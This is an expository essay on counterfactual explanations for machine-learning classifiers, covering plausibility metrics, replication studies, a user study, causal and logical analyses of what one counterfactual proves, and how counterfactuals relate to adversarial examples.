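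The prototype term doesn't enforce such agreement between features, though. *CARE* (2021) compared its own method with the prototype method and with DiCE, which looks for several diverse counterfactuals at once, on 500 test cases from each dataset. One measure was coherence, or whether features that normally go together, such as those in an "Education" group and a "Relationship" group, still fitted together after the change. CARE produced a coherent counterfactual for every input and outperformed both of the other methods. That is unsurprising because coherence was one of its objectives, but it does mean that pulling a counterfactual toward a typical example doesn't guarantee coherence.

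### Problems with IM1 and IM2

IM1 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the two reconstruction errors are. Errors of 2 and 4 give an IM1 of 0.5, and so do errors of 200 and 400, even though the counterfactual with the larger errors resembles nothing in either autoencoder's training data. Some researchers therefore recommend reporting the numerator and denominator separately.

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) exposed a more serious fault in IM2. Schut and colleagues trained the autoencoders on MNIST, then scored real training digits of the target class, which are as plausible as a counterfactual can be, and random images from EMNIST, a different dataset of handwritten characters. A measure of plausibility should separate the two sets easily. IM1 did, but the IM2 scores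 of the two sets did not differ significantly. This may be because IM2 compares the two reconstructions with each other and never with the counterfactual, so it gives a good score when both autoencoders make the same errors in reconstructing a strange image. Schut and colleagues left IM2 out of the rest of their work.

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) examine such metrics more broadly in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. They found that an almost entirely black image had a better IM2 than a recognisable 8, presumably because an image with almost no content is easy to rebuild. In another example, two counterfactuals for a handwritten 1, a 7 and a 0, looked about equally realistic, but the 7 had an IM1 twice as good. They suggest this is because a 0 has more white pixels for the autoencoders to get wrong, and conclude that IM1 is best used only for averages over many images.

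Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem when two methods reach different classes, as guided and unguided search do. Some digits may be easier to reconstruct than others, so part of the difference in IM1 between the two searches could come from the mix of digits they reach rather than the quality of each counterfactual. The published averages don't show how large this effect is or which search it favors.

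IM2 also depends on the scale of the inputs. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same MNIST counterfactuals twice, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once with values from 0 to 1, training new autoencoders for each scale. The average IM2 for prototype-guided search rose from 0.0053 to 0.0194. Much of the increase probably comes from the denominator, because a black pixel adds 0.5 to it on the first scale and nothing on the second, and most of a digit image is black. A method based on a generative model scored better than guided search on both scales. But its score on the second scale, 0.0147, looks worse than guided search's score on the first, so a reader who compared those scores from two separate papers would rank the methods in the wrong order. Hvilshøj and colleagues point to published IM2 scores that differ by about a factor of ten, probably in part because of scale.

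On photographs, the scores hardly differ between methods. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested three methods on CelebA-HQ, a set of face images, by trying to change whether the classifier labelled a face as wearing makeup. The average IM1 was 0.98 for unguided search, 0.99 for guided search and 1.03 for the generative method, whose pictures looked the most realistic. An autoencoder trained on faces with makeup can presumably rebuild a face without it almost as well, which would keep the ratio near 1 regardless of the search.

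Researchers still use both scores. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) evaluates counterfactuals with IM1 and IM2, and *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) uses IM1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes both as measures of plausibility, but with caveats.

### Results from other researchers

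Schut and colleagues also tested the prototype method, using Seldon's software with largely default settings. They compared it with their own method, which changes an input until a group of networks confidently assigns it to the new class, and with JSMA, an attack designed to fool classifiers with small changes. For each dataset, they used 100 test cases and repeated the search with ten seeds. The average IM1 scores were as follows.

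| Dataset | Prototype method | JSMA attack | Schut and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | 2.81 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Boston house prices | 2.55 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

The MNIST score for the prototype method is slightly better than in the original study, even though Schut and colleagues set a harder task by choosing the target class at random instead of using the nearest one. But JSMA, which isn't designed to produce plausible examples, scored about the same. Either the guided digits were no more plausible than adversarial examples, or IM1 doesn't measure the difference. The guided digits also needed far larger changes, with an average L1 of 47.7 against 14.4.

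The breast-cancer score is three times the 0.94 that Van Looveren and Klaise found. A randomly chosen target class can't explain the difference, because there are only two classes. Schut and colleagues used the original software, standardised the inputs in the same way, matched the settings and checked the counterfactuals for obvious faults. They also repeated the test on 19 cases, the number used in the original, instead of 100, and still couldn't reproduce the result. They have a competing method to promote, but they describe these attempts in detail, and a score from 19 tumours was likely to be fragile.

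Hvilshøj and colleagues compare guided and unguided search more directly by applying both to the same convolutional network. Their unguided method follows Wachter and colleagues' objective, and both implementations came from Seldon's software. Besides distance, they measured what they call the oracle score, which is how often a second, separately trained classifier assigned the counterfactual the same new class as the first. Adversarial changes tend to exploit the quirks of one model, so a second model should often classify the altered image differently, but both should classify a digit that has really become a 9 as a 9.

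| Dataset | Search | Distance (L1 norm + L2 norm) | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unguided | 16.1 | 73% |
| MNIST | Guided | 42.8 | 38% |
| CelebA-HQ | Unguided | 147 | 83% |
| CelebA-HQ | Guided | 344 | 33% |

The guided counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the originals as the unguided ones, and the second classifier agreed with fewer of them. On CelebA-HQ, which has only two classes, it still put about two thirds of the guided faces in their original class. Guided search also changed the predicted class for only 81% of the faces, compared with 96% for unguided search. On MNIST, both methods had an average IM1 of 0.99, so the advantage in the original experiment was missing there too. Hvilshøj and colleagues had expected the guided images to look better, but judged the two to be about equal in most cases.

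Differences in settings may partly explain why these results conflict with the original ones. Hvilshøj and colleagues used the software's defaults, including the average over the whole class that made IM1 worse in Van Looveren and Klaise's own tests. The oracle score also depends on the second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the MNIST pixels and trained a new second classifier, agreement on the unguided digits dropped from 73% to 48%, while agreement on the guided ones stayed at 38%, still lower, but by a much smaller margin.

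Another possible explanation is that guided search moves the encoding toward the new class without making the image much more like that class. The pixels that move the encoding most efficiently need not be the ones a person would change to draw a 9. If they differ, the prototype term could lower the distance in the latent space, but a second classifier would not assign the image to the new class. Hvilshøj and colleagues did not test this explanation.

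Hvilshøj and colleagues also tested the methods on FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset in which each MNIST image has a random label and a few pixels in the top left corner are coloured to match that label. Only the corner predicts the class, so a good counterfactual should change the corner and leave the digit alone. Guided search changed the predicted class in 84% of cases and unguided search in 68%, so guidance helped the search succeed here. But both methods also altered the digit enough to shift the predictions of a separate digit classifier, which agreed with 56% of the guided counterfactuals and 88% of the unguided ones. The researchers' own generative method left the digits untouched, but it was used on a different kind of network, which may partly explain its success.

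There is less evidence on success rates for tabular data. *NICE* (2021) lists the prototype method among algorithms that aim for sparse, close and plausible counterfactuals but aren't guaranteed to find one. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2023) asked a range of methods for several counterfactuals per input, and only four returned at least 80% of the number requested. The prototype method was not among them, but it is designed to return only one counterfactual, so this result is weak evidence of how often it fails when a user wants just one. The paper's own ensemble ranked first on plausibility only after the paper excluded the methods that return a single counterfactual. These were the prototype method, Dhurandhar and colleagues' method and Wachter and colleagues' method, so at least one of the three beat the ensemble on plausibility.

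### What plausibility costs

A counterfactual that has to resemble real data will usually be further from the original than one that doesn't. This extra distance is hard to measure by comparing guided and unguided search, because the prototype also changes the target class and the path. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) isolated it by running nearly the same search with and without a check that rejects outliers, but did not test prototypes. Each test covered 50 people to whom a simple model had given an unfavourable prediction, and used a stricter outlier detector to evaluate the results.

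On the Adult census data, the check cut the share of outliers from 16% to 2% and raised the average distance by about a quarter, from 0.138 to 0.171. On credit-card records from Taiwan, outliers fell from 8% to 6% and the distance hardly changed. On a small German credit dataset, neither search produced any outliers, so there were none for the check to remove. The distance added by requiring plausibility therefore depends on how often the nearest counterfactual is implausible, which is rare in some datasets.

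One of their examples also suggests that plausible counterfactuals may be of little use as advice. For someone in the Adult data who works 30 hours a week, DiCE suggested working 97 hours, in one case together with getting married and in another with a large capital gain. The plausible alternatives were to work 52 hours, to get a degree, or to work 36 hours and make a capital gain of 7,520. All three also required the person to be married. Many people in the census fit these descriptions, but few lenders would want to recommend such changes.

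### What people learn from them

The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that user studies could be the gold standard for evaluating counterfactuals meant as advice, but found that none of the papers it collected included one. A later review found that about one study in three involved users.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones and expected the plausible ones to teach people more. In their online game, the player looks after a pack of aliens and has to work out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree then predicts a growth rate between 0 and 2, and the game multiplies the size of the pack by that rate. After every second round, the game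 shows the player's last two choices with counterfactuals, which are choices that would have produced a better result.

Under the hidden rule, more leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. The other two plants made no difference.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and randomly assigned them to two groups of players. One group saw the closest counterfactual, the smallest change to their choice that would have improved the outcome. The other group saw only plausible counterfactuals, which the study defined as those that occurred in the model's training data. Using preset rules, the researchers then removed people who had rushed, failed the attention checks or repeatedly given the same response, which left 40 people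 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The closest group did better. The two groups developed differently over the 12 rounds (p = 0.017), and the closest group had significantly larger packs in the last two, with effects that are medium to large by the usual conventions (Cohen's d of 0.69 and 1.10). Averaged over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.112). Even a modest advantage would probably produce a late gap, because each round multiplies the pack left by the round before, so good choices compound. Even so, both groups rated the explanations as about equally helpful and usable.

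Kuhl and colleagues offer several explanations. A newcomer to an alien zoo doesn't know what a typical meal looks like, so a typical meal is no more believable than any other. People also tend to find an imagined event more plausible the closer it is to what actually happened, so the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible. A small correction is also easier to take in, and seeing that they only just missed may motivate people to try harder.

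The study provides less evidence about prototype guidance than its title might suggest. Its plausible counterfactuals were training examples, whereas guided search often stops well short of its prototype. More importantly, a plausible counterfactual for a house price shows the owner that expensive houses with many bedrooms also tend to have a large floor area, but the game had no such patterns among its plants for players to learn. Kuhl and colleagues created a dataset with every combination of plants in equal numbers, then trained the model on a sample of it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Whether a meal counted as plausible thus depended on which combinations happened to be in the sample. Someone who already knows the typical cases, such as a doctor looking at tumour measurements, might also react differently from a novice.

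After the game, Kuhl and colleagues asked the players which plants had mattered, which comes closer to asking what the model relies on. The closest group classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average and the plausible group 3.21, where guessing would give 2.5. Only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.255), so this result doesn't show that plausible counterfactuals work better. Asked which plants had been irrelevant, the groups scored about the same, at 3.13 and 3.18. The players given the closest counterfactuals had learned to feed the aliens better, but they were no better at naming the plants responsible.

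## What does one counterfactual prove about what a model relies on?

Anyone can verify a counterfactual by running the classifier on both inputs. Suppose the lender's classifier always gives the same output for the same input, and returns "refuse" for x0 and "approve" for x_cf. The two inputs differ only in the features that δ changes, so if the output depended on none of those features, it would be the same for both. The changed features, taken together, therefore affect the output at x0.

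This holds regardless of how the search found x_cf or whether x_cf resembles real data. Changing a few pixels in the handwritten 5 makes the classifier label it a 3. The result is a poor picture of a 3, but it proves that those pixels, as a group, can change the output for that image. It is harder to draw conclusions about a single changed feature or about the features that stayed the same.

### A narrow causal claim

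*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that counterfactuals explain a system's behaviour "in a narrow causal sense". An auditor can change one entry in a loan application and run the system again, whereas a doctor can't observe how the same patient would have fared without a drug. The claim is narrow because it concerns only what causes the system's decisions, not what causes people to default.

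*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) defines this idea more exactly as direct counterfactual dependence. The output depends on the changed features in this sense if it would have been different had those features taken their new values while every other input kept its actual value. Software can easily hold the other inputs fixed, even those that would change along with these features in real life.

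Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a set of features as explaining a decision if setting all of them to preset values changes the decision but setting only some of them doesn't. The preset value, often the average, represents the absence of evidence. Wachter and colleagues and Van Looveren and Klaise instead search for the new values.

The choice of preset values can change the explanation completely. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 12 features of loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 23%. With averages as the preset values, one refused application had six explanations, one of which was the loan amount alone, which was $16,122 above average. The researchers then kept the same regression and applicant but replaced the averages with values predicted from the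 applicant's other features, using data on approved applicants. The loan amount was just $123 above its predicted value, and the only remaining explanation was an income $32,568 lower than predicted. "The loan amount caused the refusal" therefore means "this amount, rather than the average amount, caused the refusal".

### Where importance scores and counterfactuals disagree

Fernández-Loría and colleagues mainly criticize SHAP, a popular method that gives every feature an importance score. SHAP starts with all features at their default values, switches them to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's score is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be switched.

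They construct three small systems, each with three features that equal 1 for the case at hand and 0 by default. Each system computes a score and decides "yes" if the score is at least 1.

| Score | The decision is "yes" when | SHAP scores for the decision | Minimal sets of features to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 | A1 or A2 is 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1, A2} |
| A1·A2 | A1 and A2 are both 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1}, {A2} |
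| A1 + A2 − 2·A1·A2 − A1·A3 − A2·A3 + 3·A1·A2·A3 | only A1 is 1, only A2 is 1, or all three are | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {A1}, {A2}, {A3} |

SHAP can't distinguish the three systems. In the last row it gives A3 a score of zero, although changing A3 alone turns the "yes" into a "no". Switching A3 on raises the output in two of the six orders, lowers it in two and has no effect in the other two, so the effects cancel out. Applying SHAP to the score instead of the decision can mislead in the opposite way. In the top row, A3 then gets the highest value, 10 against 6 for each of the others, although it never affects the decision. A3 adds points only when A1 or A2 is 1, and in those cases the score is already high enough for a "yes".

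These examples make a good case against reading importance scores as explanations of decisions, but a weaker one for showing someone a single counterfactual. The rows differ in their complete lists of minimal sets, so a person who sees only {A1} can't tell whether the system is the one in the middle row or the bottom row.

### Two rules for one applicant

The top two rows correspond to two rules a lender might use. Under the "either" rule, the model refuses anyone who has high debt or a low income. Under the "both" rule, it refuses only people who have both. An applicant with high debt and a low income is therefore refused in each case.

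| Debt | Income | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | Adequate | Refuse | Approve |
| Low | Low | Refuse | Approve |
| Low | Adequate | Approve | Approve |

Under the "either" rule, the only counterfactual lowers her debt and raises her income, so it includes both features the model uses. Neither change alone would alter the decision, so she would be wrong to think that paying off the debt would get her halfway to a loan.

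Under the "both" rule, either change is enough to get the applicant the loan. A search for the smallest perturbation returns whichever change is smaller, say the lower debt. The lender then truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with less debt. This explanation leaves out income, although the model uses income in the same way. She also can't rule out a third model that refuses everyone with high debt and ignores income, because it would give the same outputs for these two inputs.

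Changing a real model's cutoff, without retraining it, can affect whether changing either of two features is enough to reverse a decision or both must change. Fernández-Loría and colleagues took another refused loan and allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. At the 23% cutoff, moving either to its average was enough for approval. When they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change. SHAP assigned each feature a value of 0.5 at both cutoffs.

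### Changed features that make no difference

Suppose that the "both" rule applies and the model doesn't use the postcode, but a search returns a counterfactual with lower debt and a different postcode. Changing the two features together does change the prediction, but the lower debt alone causes that change.

A set of changed features is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it can change the prediction. The set {debt, postcode} is not subset-minimal because changing debt alone changes the prediction. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls such a set a weak contrastive explanation and reserves "contrastive explanation" for subset-minimal sets.

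In an unguided search, changing a postcode that the classifier doesn't use only increases the loss, because it raises L1 and L2 without lowering L_pred. Adding the prototype term can favor that change. If the prototype has a different postcode, moving toward it lowers L_proto whether or not the classifier uses the feature. The L1 penalty may still keep the postcode fixed, but no term in the objective measures whether changing it was necessary to alter the prediction.

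With numerical features, subset-minimality can have two meanings. Suppose a model approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least £20,000, and an applicant has an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000. One counterfactual raises the income to £35,000 and lowers the debt to £15,000. Undoing either change leaves a gap of only £15,000, so {income, debt} is subset-minimal at these values. But raising the income to £40,000 would have been enough without changing the debt, so {income, debt} is not subset-minimal if the features may take any new values. The two-feature counterfactual scores better in an unguided search, because L1 is the same for both counterfactuals and L2 is lower for two small changes than for one large one.

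Subset-minimality at the values found still shows that the model responds to every changed feature at that point, because undoing any one change while keeping the others restores the original prediction. Restoring features one at a time is a natural first test, but a full check covers every smaller combination of changes. There are six smaller combinations for three changed features and more than a billion for thirty, the number of measurements in the breast-cancer data.

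### Necessity and sufficiency

Her high debt is sufficient but not necessary for the refusal under the "either" rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the "both" rule. A set of feature values is sufficient for a prediction if the model makes that prediction for every input with those values. A value is necessary for the prediction on x0 if changing it alone can change that prediction.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, connect these ideas to the philosophy of causation. A counterfactual identifies a "but-for" cause, meaning values without which the output would have been different. Under the "either" rule, high debt is not a but-for cause of refusal, because the low income would have led to refusal anyway. The same reasoning rules out the low income, so neither would be a cause, which seems odd. Mothilal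 and colleagues therefore also use a broader notion, the "actual cause", taken from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which allows the other features to take different values first. The debt is an actual cause because it would have decided the matter if her income had been adequate.

A later definition by Halpern, which Beckers discusses, requires the other features to keep their actual values. By that definition, high debt and low income are the cause together, and neither is a cause alone. So two people can agree on every output in the table and still disagree about whether the debt caused the refusal. Reporting which changes alter the output is clearer.

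In practice, few feature values are strictly sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues also define degrees. The degree of necessity is the share of situations in which the values are a cause of the output. The degree of sufficiency is the share in which the output stays the same when those values are fixed and the others vary. They used counterfactuals to test the features ranked highest by SHAP and by LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On the Adult census data and a German credit dataset, they could generate more counterfactuals by leaving the top three features alone than by changing any of them.

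It matters that these degrees come from changing inputs. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a simpler version that measures how necessary x is for y by P(x|y), the probability of x given y. If 95% of refused applicants have high debt, high debt scores 0.95. But high debt would get the same score from a model that uses only income if nearly everyone with a low income also had high debt.

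### How reasons and counterfactuals fit together

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove an exact relationship between sufficiency and counterfactuals. They use two definitions:

- A minimal sufficient reason is a set of x0's feature values that is sufficient for the prediction and has no smaller part that is also sufficient. They call it an abductive explanation.
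- A minimal contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values while the rest stayed fixed, and that has no smaller part with this property.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of the sets. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive explanations, and vice versa. This theorem follows from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

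A sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation must share a feature. If they didn't, changing the features in the contrastive explanation would leave the whole sufficient reason in place, so the prediction couldn't change, which contradicts the definition of a contrastive explanation.

Conversely, suppose a set S shares a feature with every minimal contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with x0 on all of S but gets another class. The features on which that input differs from x0 include a minimal contrastive explanation, and none of them are in S. This contradicts the assumption about S, so S is sufficient.

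Both lending rules fit the theorem:

| | Minimal contrastive explanations | Minimal sufficient reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "Either" rule | {debt, income} | {debt}, {income} |
| "Both" rule | {debt}, {income} | {debt, income} |

Under the "either" rule, a hitting set needs one member of {debt, income}, so the minimal ones are {debt} and {income}. Under the "both" rule, it needs a member of {debt} and a member of {income}, so the only minimal one is {debt, income}. Adding a postcode that the model doesn't use wouldn't change the table.

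The theorem can also be used to catch mistakes. One of Ignatiev and colleagues' examples is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an item in an online discussion. The tree predicts "skip" for any long item. It predicts "read" for a short item that starts a new thread, and for a short follow-up by a known author. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, they give {short, new thread} as the only minimal sufficient reason, "by inspection". But {short, known author} is also sufficient, because the tree predicts "read" for such an item in any thread. The prediction changes if the item becomes long, or if it becomes a follow-up by an unknown author, so the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}, which give both sufficient reasons.

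### What the full collection adds

A single counterfactual proves that every sufficient reason for the original prediction contains at least one of the changed features. An auditor who has all the minimal contrastive explanations can work out every minimal sufficient reason. Any feature that forms a contrastive explanation on its own must be in every sufficient reason. Features that appear in no minimal contrastive explanation, such as the postcode, are also absent from every minimal sufficient reason.

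A single input can have many of these explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for models made of small decision trees and found an average of 2 per input on the Lending data, 12 on Adult and 67 on German credit. Listing them took about 0.1 seconds per input on Lending and 17 seconds on German credit. Someone who gets one counterfactual for a German credit application may therefore be seeing one of dozens of equally minimal sets.

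In another of their experiments, a model had to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by a generative network. For a real 6, many of the pixels that could each change the prediction alone were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The fakes sometimes had grey pixels there, and the model had learned to use this defect. The pattern was visible in a map of all these pixels, but one counterfactual would have shown only a single odd pixel.

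The full collection is also limited because it concerns only one input. Under the "either" rule, an applicant with high debt and an adequate income has only one minimal contrastive explanation, {debt}. The model also uses income, but her income does not affect her refusal. Sufficiency covers every combination of feature values, including those that no real applicant has. The algorithms also need a logical description of the model, which is much harder to analyse for a large neural network than for a set of small trees.

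The theorem also covers only the question "why this class and not some other?", not questions about a specific alternative, such as why the image is a 9 and not a 7. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) addresses such questions by computing causes for both outcomes and comparing them.

A list of feature sets also doesn't show how the output varies with each feature. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) give an example in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*. A bank refuses Mr Jones a loan on an income of $32,000 but would approve it on $35,000. His income might have no effect on the decision until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA, and the counterfactual would be the same in both cases. White and d'Avila Garcez follow the philosopher James Woodward in holding that an explanation needs a general relationship as well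 as particular counterfactuals that the relationship supports. Here the relationship is an equation linking the prediction to the features.

White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model around x0 and checks it against real counterfactuals. For one person in the Adult data, the model gave a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 57%, while the equation predicted 61%. The equation gives far more information than a single counterfactual because it can estimate the effects of changes that nobody has tried. But it is only approximate, whereas the counterfactual is exact, and White and d'Avila Garcez accept that an accurate equation may be too complex for a bank customer.

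### Requirements that conflict

Some of these limits would remain whatever search one used. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine requirements that one might place on a method for producing counterfactual explanations and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible to satisfy together. They also identify five types of explanation, which divide into two forms:

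- *If it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different.* E consists of values that the input actually has. Amgoud and Cooper call E a necessary reason.
- *If it were the case that E, the decision would have been different.* E consists of new values. They call E a sufficient reason, but it is a reason against the original decision. (Ignatiev and colleagues' sufficient reasons guarantee the original decision.)

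One example is a classifier that suggests where to take a friend. It picks the beach on any hot day. It picks the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the day is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

On a hot day, the heat is a necessary reason for choosing the beach, because the classifier picks something else at any other temperature. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier picks the cinema, and that decision has no necessary reason. Replacing "reading" with "skiing" changes the decision, but replacing it with "climbing" doesn't. Replacing "freezing" with "hot" also changes it, but replacing it with "mild" doesn't. Changing both values can also leave the decision the same, since the classifier picks the cinema on a mild day with a friend who likes skiing.

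That case shows why three of the requirements conflict. No method can always return an explanation, build it only from the input's own values, and guarantee that the decision changes no matter which other values replace them.

The familiar methods can use values other than the input's own. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that returns the closest input with a different class, including those of Wachter and colleagues and of Dhurandhar and colleagues, produces what they call credulous sufficient reasons, the least demanding of the five types. The new values change the decision for x0 when everything else stays the same, but they may not do so for any other input. "Skiing" is one such reason for the reader on a freezing day, although the classifier would assign a skier to the cinema in mild weather. Guided counterfactuals belong to the same type, since this type only requires an input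 that the model assigns to another class. The advantage of these methods is that they can always find an answer in principle, because some input with a different class always exists.

Amgoud and Cooper also criticise contrastive explanations that consist only of feature names, as in Ignatiev and colleagues' work. If a feature has many possible values, knowing that some new value would change the decision doesn't help a person who wants to know which value would. I think this criticism is right when the explanation is meant as advice, but an auditor who wants to know which features matter can still use the names.

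Two methods that both aim for few changes can still reveal different features that a model relies on. Suppose a lender approves anyone with low debt, and also anyone with both an adequate income and a long time in their job. An applicant who falls short on all three has two subset-minimal sets of changes, {debt} and {income, years in job}. A method that looks for the smallest number of changes returns only {debt}, so for this applicant it never reveals that income or time in the job matters. Amgoud and Cooper show that finding either a subset-minimal counterfactual or one with the fewest changes is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast in every case), even when the model is a known logical formula with only yes-or-no features.

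### Valid and invalid inferences

The table assumes that someone has run the model on x0 and x_cf and found that the predicted class differs.

| Inference from one counterfactual | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The changed features, taken together, affect the output here. | Yes | Nothing else differs between the two inputs. |
| The unchanged values were not enough to guarantee the original prediction. | Yes | They are the same in x_cf, which gets a different class. |
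| If only one feature changed, the model depends on it here. | Yes | The other features stayed fixed. |
| If the changes are subset-minimal, each changed feature affects the output. | Yes, with the other changes in place | Undoing any one of them brings back the original prediction. |
| Every changed feature affects the output. | No | The postcode may have changed too. |
| Changing just one of the features would help. | No | Under the "either" rule, it has no effect. |
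| The model doesn't use the unchanged features. | No | Under the "both" rule, one counterfactual omits income or debt. |
| The feature that changed most matters most. | No | The sizes depend on the units and on how the search measures distance. |
| A larger change in the same direction would also work. | No | The model may switch back to the original class further on. |
| The same change would work for someone else. | No | "Skiing" changes the decision on a freezing day but not on every other day. |
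| The changed features cause the outcome that the model predicts. | No | The model may use a feature that only accompanies the real cause. |

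## When does a counterfactual show only a nearby decision boundary?

Suppose a lender's model adds 3 points to an applicant's score for each unit of one feature and 2 points for each unit of another, and approves anyone whose score reaches a cutoff. An applicant is 6 points short. She could raise the first feature by 2, raise the second by 3, or combine smaller changes that add up to 6 points. The weights are the same for every applicant, so we know what the model relies on, but which features the counterfactual changes depends on how the search measures distance.

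A search that minimises the total absolute change alters only the first feature, by 2, because that feature yields the most points per unit. A search that minimises Euclidean (straight-line) distance alters both features in proportion to their weights:

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w,

where m is the number of points needed and w is the list of weights. Here ‖w‖² = 3² + 2² = 13, so δ = (6/13) · (3, 2), or about (1.38, 0.92). Its Euclidean length is 1.66, compared with 2 for the change to the first feature alone. Its total absolute change is 2.31, again compared with 2, so each counterfactual is the closest by its own measure.

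Now suppose the second feature is savings in thousands of pounds, and the lender starts recording it in tens of thousands. One new unit is worth ten old ones, so the weight becomes 20 and every applicant's score stays the same. However, the smallest total absolute change now alters only savings, by 0.3. The smallest Euclidean change is about (0.04, 0.29), which is also almost entirely in savings. Changing the units has therefore changed which feature the explanation mainly alters, even though the model is the same.

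Wachter and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which scales with the feature when its units change. The search then changes the feature with the largest product of weight and deviation. If both features have a deviation of 1 in the old units, the products are 3 and 2, and the search changes the first feature. If savings vary twice as much among the lender's customers, the products are 3 and 4, and the search changes savings. The applicant's explanation depends on how much other people's savings vary, even though her score does not.

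In this example, the dependence at least applies to more than one applicant. Raising the first feature by 2 adds 6 points for every applicant, so anyone up to 6 points short would get a loan. If the decision boundary is curved, a small change may switch the class of one input and hardly any others.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In one well-known case, an image classifier classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) points out that the same optimisation problem can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. In each case, the goal is to find an input close to the original that gets a chosen output.

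The overlap extends to particular algorithms. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare Wachter and colleagues' method with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly takes the shortest step to the boundary of a linear approximation of the model. If the model really is linear, that step is the Euclidean formula above, so an attacker who ran DeepFool on the refused application would also get (1.38, 0.92). With squared Euclidean distance, the counterfactual method's solution simplifies to

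δ = m · w / (‖w‖² + λ),

where λ is the weight on distance. As λ approaches zero, the two answers become identical. (The paper gives a nonzero λ at which they are supposed to coincide, but in this example that value leaves the applicant about 0.46 points short.) For other models, the equivalence holds only as far as a linear approximation around x0 is accurate.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove a similar result for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attack's loss stays positive until the target class has the highest score, and the prediction term in unguided search, L_pred, follows nearly the same rule.

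Keeping the search near real data doesn't separate counterfactual methods from adversarial attacks either. The counterfactual method C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change in the latent space of a generative model, and so does the attack "natural adversarial examples". Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two objectives are identical if both methods use the same networks and C-CHVAE doesn't hold any features fixed.

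Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations really differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are formally equivalent and differ only in what the features mean to people. A person can understand an explanation about income and debt, but a list of altered pixels doesn't match any reason they could give. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

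Freiesleben objects that researchers have also built adversarial examples from features that people understand. In his loan example, an applicant gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she does. He argues that misclassification is what defines an adversarial example. A classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks similar to a given 3, but no adversarial examples.

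This definition helps show why an adversarial example can still be good evidence about a model, because a model can rely on a feature whether or not its answer is correct. The bank would regard the false claim about pets as an attack, but an auditor would learn from the same two inputs that the number of pets can decide whether someone gets a loan. Likewise, the altered handwritten 5 is evidence that the model relies on the changed pixels, even if nobody can see why they should matter.

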